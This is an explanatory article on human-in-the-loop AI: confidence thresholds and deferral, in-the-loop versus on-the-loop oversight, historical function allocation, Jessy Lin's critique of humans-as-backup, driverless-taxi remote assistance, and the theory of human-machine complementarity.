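# Human-in-the-loop AI: how people select, correct and approve machine output, and how well it works

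## What a human-in-the-loop system is

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine produces a prediction, a draft or a proposed action, and a person selects, corrects, approves or replaces that output as part of the system's normal operation. Examples include translation software whose output a translator revises, a coding assistant that asks before it deletes a file, and software that marks suspicious spots on scans before a radiologist reads them. Organisations build such systems mostly because the machine is fast and cheap but makes mistakes that somebody ought to catch. Whether the person catches them depends a good deal on how designers arrange the work.

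### An insurance claim, step by step

In an invented but ordinary insurance claim, a policyholder uploads photographs of a cracked windscreen and a repair bill for $400. A model processes the file and recommends payment, with a confidence of 0.93. The insurer automatically pays claims above its confidence threshold of 0.97 and queues those below it, including this one, for a human claims handler. The handler reviews the photographs alongside the recommendation and can accept the recommendation, edit it (pay $370, because the policy does not cover the wiper blades on the bill) or replace it with a refusal. The software logs the recommendation, the confidence and the handler's decision. Engineers can use the log to retrain the model, and auditors can use it to count how often handlers disagree with the model.

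Researchers use the terms routing and deferral for the sorting step, which decides case by case whether to use the machine's answer or the person's. The threshold depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a wrong payment costs the insurer $400, a review costs $12 of the handler's time, and the handler always spots a bad claim. If the model's confidence is p, paying without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $400, which is less than $12 only when p is above 0.97. If the handler spots just 60% of bad claims, a review saves only (1 − p) × $240, and the threshold drops to 0.95. An insurer that followed this calculation would therefore send fewer claims to a less careful reviewer, although "a person checks the doubtful cases" would describe the system with either reviewer.

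The calculation also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the claims it scores at 90% should turn out as predicted. If the model gives a batch of claims a confidence of 0.97 but is right about only 90% of them, each automatic payment saves a $12 review but has an expected loss of $40.

### Five jobs for the person

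"A human in the loop" can mean a person doing any of five rather different things.

| Job | Everyday example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates | Tapping one of three replies that an email program suggests | No reply goes out |
| Correct a draft | Fixing the names in an automatic transcript of a meeting | The transcript circulates with its errors, unless someone has to release it |
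| Approve an action | Clicking "allow" when a coding assistant asks to run a command | The command does not run |
| Take over after failure | Answering a caller whom the automated phone menu could not help | The caller stays stuck |
| Label data for training | Marking a message as spam | The filter keeps running and learns nothing from that message |

When the handler cuts the payment to $370, the change corrects today's draft and may become a training label next month, so one act can do two jobs. The researcher Jessy Lin criticised "humans-as-backup", the arrangement in which the machine tries first and a person takes over if it fails. Of these jobs, approval has spread fastest recently because of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without waiting for instructions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that an agent's user is now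 both the person who wants the task done and the person who judges whether each step is safe.

### In, on and out of the loop

The last column of the table marks an important distinction. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the phrase "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least sure of and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what would happen without the person. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Someone is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If nobody has either role, people are out of the loop.

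On this account, a required signature is a gate even if the signer never reads the page. A person can therefore be in the loop, because the process cannot continue without them, and still pay no attention to what they approve. This is why Baum and Laux doubt that a formal sign-off meets a legal duty of oversight.

The answer also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on it for routing. The driver can't intervene during the braking, but somebody who adjusts the brakes' sensitivity beforehand still has what they call anticipatory control. They also count periodic review of past decisions as being on the loop asynchronously, because it can change only future decisions.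 At the insurer, the handler is in the loop for claims in the queue. Nobody reviews individual high-confidence claims before they are paid, but an auditor who samples last week's automatic payments is on the loop asynchronously, and the manager who chose 0.97 and can revise it is on the loop in the anticipatory way.

Other writers distinguish systems by whether the AI or the person leads. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" only for systems in which the AI drives the process and people step in selectively. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI only advises, which would include a judge who consults a computed risk score before sentencing. The same judge is a human in the loop in Baum and Laux's usage, because no sentence follows without a judge. Neither usage is wrong, but a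 buyer who reads "human-in-the-loop" in a product brochure cannot tell which is meant. The broad sense of the term covers all these arrangements.

### Three lineages

Some of the confusion is historical. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields, and each had a different person in mind.

The oldest tradition is control engineering, especially in aviation. A control loop acts on something, measures the result and adjusts. A pilot flying by hand does all of this, while a pilot using an autopilot sets the heading and watches the machine do it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, called this arrangement supervisory control: starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They found it in power plants and modern aircraft, and admitted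 that designers were "neophytes" who knew little about how to allocate functions between people and computers or how errors arose between them. Industry and government were adopting the technology anyway. In this tradition the person is there to prevent harm, and the lasting worry, which Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983, is that automation leaves operators badly prepared to step in when they have to.

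In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person's role is to authorise the weapon's action. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons into three classes: those whose action a human must initiate (in the loop), those whose action a human may abort (on the loop), and those that involve no human action (out of the loop). The debate concerns the legal and moral question of who decides to use force.

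In machine learning, the phrase has a milder meaning. The person supplies information that improves the model, by labelling examples or by steering the program as it works. Ge Wang, a Stanford professor of computer music, describes an example in Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019). Researchers had struggled for decades to fully automate the separation of a recording into vocals, bass and drums. Wang's student Nick Bryan built a tool in which the user scribbles roughly on a picture of the sound to show where each instrument is prominent, listens to the result and scribbles again. The tool outperformed its fully automatic rivals, and a user who loses concentration does no more harm than leaving the recording badly separated.

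The same person now fills the roles that came from these lineages. Someone who clicks "allow" for an AI agent is supposed to prevent accidents and authorise consequential acts, and the click may also become training data.

### Dividing the work, from Fitts to 2019

People were asking how to split tasks between humans and machines long before modern AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements comparing the two. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce the full list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, humans surpassed the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines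 were better at five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Parts of the human column now look dated, most obviously long-term storage. Fitts and his co-authors expected this, and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Dodou report a deeper objection from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list, because giving a function to a computer changes what the remaining human is good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate a function when the machine does it better. That seems a fair description of history, but it helps less with the insurance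 claim, where the machine and the handler can both do the job and the question is which of them should do it this time.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a closer partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Part of Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by doing things like finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. He also left very improbable situations to people, because many small probabilities add up to something too large to neglect. He distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, which their builders had meant to automate fully and which kept human operators mainly for the functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He did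 not think the partnership would last forever, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, but he thought the interim might be "10 or 500" years.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, which people operate from a distance. Its lasting contribution was a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a later wording of the scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. Baum and Laux point out that the human's role changes here from approving actions to stopping them, though the change is only one step on the scale. Thomas Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In 2000, he, Raja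 Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme so that designers could set a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

By the 1990s the argument had moved to office software, where some wanted programs that act on the user's behalf and others wanted better tools under the user's direct control. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed twelve principles for combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, person and machine take turns directing the work. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned an incoming email, estimated the probability that the reader wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the reader to correct.

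When should it act? Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does want help, and L the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is better on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × L, so the threshold is

p* = L / (L + B).

The insurer's threshold comes from the same formula. Paying a good claim automatically saves a $12 review, so B is 12. Paying a bad one automatically loses $400 but still saves the review, so L is 388 and the threshold is 388/400, or 0.97. Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, and less good when the user does. The program therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing when p is below the lower one, asks when p is between them, and acts when p is above the higher one. The thresholds change with circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted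 pop-up does more harm, so L rises and the program should need more confidence before it acts. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user.

Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and Vorvoreanu, 2019) gave designers eighteen rules. According to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the team started from more than 150 scattered recommendations and had 49 design practitioners test the rules on 20 popular products. The rules cover a user's first contact with a system, ordinary use, the moments when the system is wrong, and change over time. They treat error as a normal condition to design for, whereas Fitts had only compared what people and machines do better.

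### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that a person with the machine does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with the machine does better than either alone. The two are easy to confuse, but a product can achieve augmentation without complementarity.

Suppose a handler working alone decides 80 of 100 claims correctly, and the model alone decides 90. Their mistakes overlap only partly:

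| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler alone right | 74 | 6 |
| Handler alone wrong | 16 | 4 |

Now the handler decides with the model's recommendation on the screen. Assume that the 74 claims both get right alone stay right and the 4 both get wrong stay wrong. On the 16 claims that only the model gets right, the handler accepts the recommendation 10 times and overrules it 6 times. On the 6 claims that only the handler gets right alone, the handler follows the model's wrong recommendation 4 times and overrules it twice. The pair therefore decides 74 + 10 + 2 = 86 claims correctly. This is augmentation, because the handler alone gets 80 right, but it falls short of complementarity, because the model alone gets 90 right.

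Wang's essay optimistically claims that a hybrid system "can do no worse than fully automated systems", since the person can always defer to the machine. The handler here could have scored 90 by deferring every time. The option to defer helps only if the person knows when to use it, and a handler who always knew when to defer would have scored 96.

The 4 claims on which the handler gave up a correct answer are cases of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, a handler who checks only the highlighted lines of a bill may overlook a forged date further down. Discussions of oversight focus mostly on automation bias, but eliminating it would raise this pair's score only to 90, the same as the model alone. To score above 90, the handler would also have to overrule less of the model's correct advice.

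## Jessy Lin's argument against using people only as a backup

In the June 2020 essay *Rethinking human-AI interaction*, Jessy Lin compared machine learning at the time to computing in the punched-card era, when programmers handed in a box of cards and came back the next day for a printout. To get a model to do something, people labelled many examples and waited while it trained, and they had few other ways to tell it what they wanted. The usual remedy was more data or a better model. Lin thought this neglected how people and models work together, which was half of the problem.

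### Why the backup tends to stay

Lin argued against humans-as-backup systems, such as a customer-service chatbot that passes confusing requests to a human agent. Her first premise, which explains why companies like these systems, is that each failure the person handles is also a training example of a case the machine can't yet handle. A company that collects enough of these examples should need the person less and less, until it has what Lin calls a Big Red Button system, which does the whole task at the press of a button.

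Her second premise is that rare cases usually spoil this plan, and the backup that a company meant to be temporary becomes permanent. She quotes the founder of Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that had just closed, who found that failures become harder to collect as the model improves. If a truck fails once in 1,000 miles, a million miles of driving gives its engineers 1,000 failures to learn from. Once they cut the rate to one failure in 100,000 miles, the same million miles gives them ten. In some jobs the cases also keep changing. People constantly post new memes and find new ways to insult each other on Facebook, for example, so moderators have to keep labelling posts for its moderation software.

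This makes her third premise, that people work badly in a process designed for a machine, more serious. Drivers are slow to take over from automation, and translators dislike correcting clumsy machine drafts. A company might put up with that for a year while it collects data, but it's a poor way to run a permanent operation. Lin adds that the human's interface tends to be an afterthought, because the main aims are to collect data and keep up the illusion of autonomy for as long as possible.

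She concludes that designers should look for other arrangements, and suggests changing the loop (who directs the work), the inputs (how people tell the machine what they want) and the outputs (what the machine produces). Her first three premises show only that using people as a backup has drawbacks. Her case for the alternatives rests on examples, several of which come from published experiments.

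### Changing the loop: guided search and chess

Lin prefers a loop in which the person directs the work and the machine helps, as when translation software suggests the next few words while the translator writes. Her strongest quantitative evidence comes from interactive optimisation, in which a person steers a program searching for a good schedule or delivery route. The person can contribute knowledge that is hard to explain to a computer, such as what a manager knows about the staff when drawing up a monthly rota. People can also improve the search itself, and Lin quotes a finding that unguided search took more than an hour on average to match ten minutes of guided search.

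The finding is from Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*. Tabu search starts with some solution, tries every small change to it and makes the best one, even if the result is worse than before. It temporarily forbids changes that would undo its recent ones, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same solutions. In this version, the user watches the current solution on a screen and can alter it by hand, go back to an earlier one, or freeze parts of it. Freezing can greatly reduce the number of possible solutions. For example, seven jobs can be put in 5,040 different orders. If the program may only swap neighbouring jobs and the user freezes the third, no job can move past it. That leaves 2 possible orders for the jobs before it and 24 for those after it, or 48 in total.

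The researchers trained students for two to four hours and gave them ten minutes per problem. In the Delivery problem, the student planned a route that delivered as many packages as possible, to 300 scattered customers, within a maximum distance. In the Crossing problem, the student rearranged a network diagram so that fewer lines crossed. Unguided search took an average of 61 minutes to match the guided result on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing. The full results, for 20 guided trials of each problem, are less one-sided:

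| Time given to unguided search | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

Lin quoted the average correctly, but it is misleading about a typical Delivery trial. Unguided search beat half of the guided results within 20 minutes, and the average is over an hour because the other half took much longer to beat. Guidance did better on Crossing, although its losses there were larger than its wins. The comparison also leaves out the value of the person's time, and ten minutes of a trained student's attention may well be worth more than an hour of a desktop computer's time. Klau and colleagues wanted to show only that "some people can guide search, not that most people can".

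On Delivery, a good strategy for people was to remove a whole cluster of distant customers at once and then restart the search. The program was unlikely to find this on its own, because dropping one or two of those customers saves very little distance. In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, started from solutions that the program had already worked on for five hours. Half an hour of guidance improved these solutions about as much as ten more hours of unguided search, but both gains were small.

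*Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003), a follow-up from the same group, has evidence for and against Lin's argument. In a task that involved packing rectangles into the smallest possible space, users took about 15 minutes to get one percentage point closer to the optimum than the program had in two hours, though it probably helped that they knew the score they had to beat. On a simplified protein-folding problem, users found the search hard to guide. But while making it less tedious to move the protein chain by hand, the researchers invented a new kind of move. They added it to the automatic search, which then found new best solutions to three benchmark problems without guidance. A person's insight had become part of the program, which could then use it without the person, roughly as the advocates of full automation had hoped. The researchers left open whether guidance becomes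 more or less valuable as algorithms get faster.

That question matters a lot for chess, Lin's other model of human direction. In freestyle chess, players may consult chess programs, called engines, as much as they like. In 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire, a soccer coach and a database administrator rated 1381 and 1685, beat a grandmaster rated above 2600 who also had a computer. The amateurs ran several engines, learned which did better in which positions, and switched between them, sometimes ignoring them all.

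This is good evidence that skill with engines can matter more than skill at chess. But both sides consisted of people with computers, so the result isn't evidence that a person improves on an engine playing alone. Lin makes that broader claim, writing that human-machine teams "consistently win out over pure AI players", but gives no match results for it. Engines are also far stronger than they were in 2005, which leaves a person fewer mistakes to correct. Chess would support her argument today only if a team using current engines could beat the same engines playing alone, and the 2005 result isn't evidence either way.

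### Changing the inputs: sliders for pathologists

In 2020 the standard way to tell a model what to do was to label examples. Lin wanted people to be able to instruct models in the terms they already think in, such as rules of thumb or concepts like "inflammation". A tool called Snorkel can turn rules of thumb into training labels.

Her example of concepts is SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from samples of tissue. Cai, Reif and colleagues built it to find images from past patients that resemble the one under examination, and they describe it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). Finding similar images is difficult because "similar" means different things in different cases. A pathologist might care about inflammation at one moment and want the software to ignore it the next.

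SMILY handles this with sliders. A neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which works like a set of coordinates: images that look alike end up close together. To make a slider for fused glands (a feature that helps to distinguish grades of prostate cancer), pathologists mark some images that contain them. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates those images from others, and the direction at right angles to the boundary is the direction of "more fused glands". Call that direction v and the position of the pathologist's image q. Moving the slider to +0.5 gives a new position,

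q′ = q + 0.5v,

and the software returns the images nearest to q′. Nobody has to retrain the network. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one learned from all the labels (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction).

The sliders worked as intended. Pathologists who did not know which results came from the slider rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 in results with the slider and 2.6 in results without it. However, at its maximum, the fused-glands slider sometimes brought up benign tissue with small dots that looked similar.

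Twelve pathologists then each diagnosed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary grid of similar images. They rated SMILY's examples as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the system as more capable, and they put in less effort. All twelve preferred SMILY. It had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but 72 diagnoses are only enough to detect a large effect, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would need a full clinical trial.

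Lin writes that the ideas behind SMILY can improve trust while giving "better results", but she is referring to search results. The study does not show that patients got better diagnoses. More trust without a measured gain in accuracy could even be a bad sign, because a pathologist who trusts the tool more may also accept more of its mistakes. However, some of the pathologists used the controls to test the algorithm and work out whether an error was theirs or the software's, as a careful reviewer should. Lin also imagined doctors adding their own concepts on the spot by labelling about 20 examples. The method seems to allow this, but the researchers left it for future work.

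### Changing the outputs: a simulated tax system

Lin's last proposal is that machine learning should sometimes help people understand a problem instead of solving it for them. A policymaker could try a tax in a simulated economy, rather than ask a model for the best rate, and might discover from the results that the stated goal was wrong. In Lin's example, someone sets out to maximise equality and productivity, then realises that they also want to avoid extreme poverty for certain groups.

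The AI Economist is her main example. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the journal version of the work she discussed, describe a small world in which four or ten simulated workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. Each worker learns by trial and error to get as much after-tax income as possible for as little labour as possible. A simulated government learns at the same time. It sets the tax rate for each income bracket in each of ten simulated years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. In one version, the government's score is

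social welfare = equality × productivity,

so a society that is equal but poor scores badly, and so does one that is rich but very unequal.

Without being programmed to do so, less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while more skilled workers learned to buy them and build. Some also learned to alternate years of high and low income to pay less tax. In one four-worker world, the learned tax policy scored 12% higher on equality and productivity than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a much simpler economy, where the Saez formula is provably the best, the system reached the same answer, which is some evidence that the method works.

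In games with human players recruited online, the learned tax policy achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula, though it did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. Lin overstated this result by reporting that the learned taxes beat other schedules. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are "not meant to be applied in the real world", and Lin acknowledged that the simulation leaves out many social and political factors.

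Later work has made the simulations larger and the methods simpler. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) used a language model as the policymaker and outperformed the earlier methods. Those methods turned out to be more complicated than necessary, because a fixed tax rate was enough for the existing simulations. *LLM Economist* (2025) also used language models for the taxpayers, simulating 100 of them under US tax brackets, although their skills never change. These projects measure which tax policy scores highest. Lin claimed that policymakers would come to understand the trade-offs better, and a high score for a tax policy is not evidence of that. Testing her claim would require having policymakers use the simulator and seeing what they learned.

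### When a backup is good enough

Lin did not want people closely involved in everything. She thought humans-as-backup suits a task that meets three conditions:

1. The machine is already close to the performance and reliability that the task needs.
2. The machine's objective is really all there is to the problem.
3. The machine should be responsible for the task.

Cooling a data centre probably meets all of these conditions. Recommending videos doesn't meet the condition about the objective, since viewers want videos they like but may also want to discover new interests and waste less time. Lin opens a related piece, *Rethinking hybrid human-AI systems*, with a more serious case of the same problem, Russia's use of fake Facebook accounts before the 2016 US election, and criticises systems that maximised clicks but worsened social outcomes. Decisions about who gets a job or goes to prison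 don't meet the condition about responsibility, however accurate the machine is.

Applying the conditions can lead to different conclusions about two parts of the same job. An insurer might reasonably let software pay small windscreen claims and call on a handler only when its confidence is low. That arrangement would not suit refusals if the insurer thinks a person should have to answer for them.

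The condition about performance is the hardest to apply because it partly depends on a forecast. Lin warns that a company expecting to succeed with "a little more" data is taking a huge risk, because nobody knows in advance how much data it will need to reach a given level of reliability. She is more confident when the task is a standard one, such as labelling images, when engineers understand the unusual cases, or when mistakes don't matter much.

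Lin's examples show that there is an alternative to using people only as a backup, but not that it is better. SMILY is enough to show that the alternative exists, because it gives people a job other than labelling data or taking over from the machine. But none of the three projects compared its system with one that used people only as a backup. Klau and colleagues compared a person and a program with the program alone, Cai and colleagues compared two search tools that were both directed by the pathologist, and Zheng and colleagues compared tax policies. A fair test would give the same people the same model in both arrangements, on the same cases, and count the errors and the hours worked.

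### Driverless taxis as a test

Self-driving cars were Lin's main example of a technology that was not close enough. In 2020 she reported that the industry's consensus had shifted to "at least 10 years away". They arrived sooner than that. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

People still help these cars, but differently from the safety drivers Lin described. When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent answers or suggests what to do, and the software can use the advice or reject it. The agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Gerardo Interiano, 2026) describes a similar system for Aurora's driverless trucks, which might request help with an unusual road closure.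 If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Other companies give people more control. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide, in China, use true remote driving.

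All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over the week's 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, even if the agents are never idle, compared with the whole ride for a taxi driver.

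Lin's second premise therefore looks half right. After years of collecting data, the companies still employ people to handle unusual cases. But she expected those cases to keep the technology from working reliably for a long time, and they did not. Having about one person for every 43 cars is a very different business from having one in every car, though "humans-as-backup" describes both.

Remote assistance also suggests a limit to her third premise. A safety driver may have a second or two to understand a situation and take the wheel, but a remote agent has time to look at the camera feeds and think if the car can stop safely and wait. Much of the difficulty of the traditional backup role comes from the deadline, which engineers can sometimes remove without giving the person any more say in directing the work. Markey's office points out that this depends on the car being able to reach a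 safe place without advice. Connection delay matters too. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits it.

A remote agent can also make a mistake that the software fails to catch. Every company assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

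### The spread of conversation

Lin wrote that the most important advances in human-computer interaction had "looked nothing like intelligent, conversational, human-like machines". She had in mind the mouse, the hyperlink and the spreadsheet, and as a description of the past this was fair. She also used it to argue that designers should improve interaction without waiting for more intelligent machines. Later events count against that argument, because the interface that spread most widely after 2020 was the chatbot, which depended on better models.

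Chatbots gave people much of what Lin wanted from new inputs. A lawyer can now type "find the clauses that would let the supplier raise prices" without labelling examples or waiting for an engineer to build a control. If the answer is too broad, the lawyer can say so and try again. Sliders still have advantages for some work. SMILY's sliders let a pathologist move gradually between fewer and more fused glands and see where a borderline case belongs, which is awkward to do in words.

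Chat has changed the loop less. The model usually produces a complete draft, and the user reads it for mistakes. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) think that checking for correctness is the wrong use of a person's effort in creative work. They compare generative AI to a potter's clay and propose that the person should shape it, observe what it does, disrupt it and select from the results. The disruption matters because the models tend to settle on a conventional resolution. Their writing tool, Loom, has the user direct a group of simulated characters. Like Lin's, theirs is a design argument, with a prototype to show that the idea is possible.

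AI agents are moving much other work back towards the arrangement that Lin criticised. Axios (2025) observed in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that agents need less supervision than chatbots, which need a person's prompts to work. Someone who gives an agent a long task may hear nothing until it finishes, gets stuck or asks for permission, and then has to make sense of work they had no part in.

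## When a person and a machine together can beat both: the theory

Researchers have worked out fairly precisely when a person and a machine can do better together than either alone. Most of their results concern questions with a right answer, such as whether a claim is valid or a scan shows a fracture. The accuracy of the person and the machine often matters less than how much their mistakes overlap and whether anyone knows about the overlap.

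### Complementarity as a comparison of losses

To compare a team with its members, researchers give each mistake a cost, called a loss, and average it over the same set of cases. Write L_H for the person's average loss, L_M for the machine's and L_T for the team's. The team achieves complementarity if

L_T < min(L_H, L_M),

so it has to beat whichever partner does better alone. If every mistake counts as 1, the losses on the 100 insurance claims described earlier are 0.20 for the handler, 0.10 for the model and 0.14 for the two together, so the pair misses complementarity by 0.04.

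Measuring loss in dollars instead of mistakes can reverse this result. Suppose a wrong payment costs the insurer $400 and a wrong refusal costs $100. Suppose also that all 10 of the model's mistakes are wrong payments, and that the handler's 20 mistakes are 14 wrong payments and 6 wrong refusals. Those refusals are the 6 claims on which the handler overruled correct advice. The handler alone then costs the insurer $6,200 and the model alone $4,000. The pair makes 8 wrong payments and 6 wrong refusals, which cost $3,800. The pair makes more mistakes than the model, but they cost less in total, so it achieves complementarity in dollars but not in accuracy.

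### The ceiling for choosing between two answers

Suppose the final answer must be either the person's or the machine's. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever at least one of the two was right, so its accuracy would be

ceiling = machine's accuracy + share of cases in which the machine is wrong and the person is right.

For the claims, the best-of-both score is 90% + 6% = 96%. No way of choosing between the two answers can do better, because the chosen answer's loss on each case is at least the smaller of the two losses, so its average loss is at least the average of those smaller losses. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) gives this proof and argues that teams in high-stakes work should have to beat the best-of-both score. By that standard, choosing between two answers never counts as complementarity, however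 well it is done. The usual standard seems more useful to an insurer deciding whether to employ handlers, since nobody can buy a perfect router.

The ceiling is also 100% minus the share of cases that both get wrong, which is why overlapping mistakes lower it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for this share. If the person's error rate is e_H, the machine's is e_M and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then

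P(both wrong) = e_H e_M + ρ √(e_H (1 − e_H) e_M (1 − e_M)).

The correlation is zero if one partner's mistakes carry no information about the other's, and positive if the two tend to go wrong on the same cases. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the formula reduces to 0.02 + 0.12ρ:

| Correlation of mistakes | Both wrong, per 100 claims | Routing ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 98% |
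| 0.17 (the earlier example) | 4 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 92% |
| 0.67 | 10 | 90% |

In the last row the handler gets wrong every claim that the model gets wrong, and even perfect routing gains nothing over the model.

A partner's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling. A handler who gets 88 claims right but catches 2 of the model's 10 mistakes gives a ceiling of 92%. One who gets 70 right but catches 9 of the mistakes gives a ceiling of 99%. Getting near 99% would be hard, though, because this handler and the model disagree on 38 claims. To reach the ceiling, the router has to choose the handler's answer on the 9 the model got wrong and the model's answer on the other 29.

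Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out how often each partner must be right in such disagreements for the team to beat both. A team that always keeps an answer both partners agree on beats the machine only if the person is right more often than wrong when the team sides with the person. To beat the person, the machine must likewise be right more often than wrong when the team sides with the machine. In the claims example, the team sided with the handler 8 times and the handler was right twice, so the team got 4 fewer claims right than the model alone. It sided with the model 14 times and the model was right 10 times, so the team got 6 more claims right than the handler alone.

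They applied this analysis to seven diagnostic studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Their counts also yield the routing ceiling for each study, as in these four:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Routing ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
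| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |

The final decisions beat both partners in three of the seven studies, including the last two here. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. On the knee scans, they kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. The room for improvement was large, but the clinicians could not tell which disagreements to win. (The AI was simulated in some of the studies, including those of knee scans and heart tracings.)

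In the X-ray study, 10 final decisions were right even though the clinician and the AI had both been wrong at first. Looking at an image again can change a clinician's mind even when the machine's answer matches their first opinion. A person who goes back to the evidence can therefore sometimes exceed the ceiling that strictly limits a router.

### Ways of combining two judgements

The confidence threshold comes from Chow's 1970 reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty c. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. The insurer's threshold of 0.97 follows this rule, because a $12 review costs 3% as much as a $400 mistake, which makes c 0.03. The rule's weakness is that c stays the same whether the reviewer would almost certainly get the case right or would be guessing.

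Learning to defer brings the reviewer into the calculation. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a version in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed the theory. Their system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the expert. The system's loss counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. To minimise this loss, the system should defer on a case x when

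max P(answer is right | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x),

where the left side is the probability of the likeliest answer given what the model can see. If the model is 85% sure about a hail claim and the handler gets 95% of such claims right, the claim should go to the handler. If the model is only 60% sure about an engine fault but the handler is right half the time, the model should keep it. No single confidence threshold could get both of these right, because any threshold high enough to pass on the hail claim would pass on the engine fault too.

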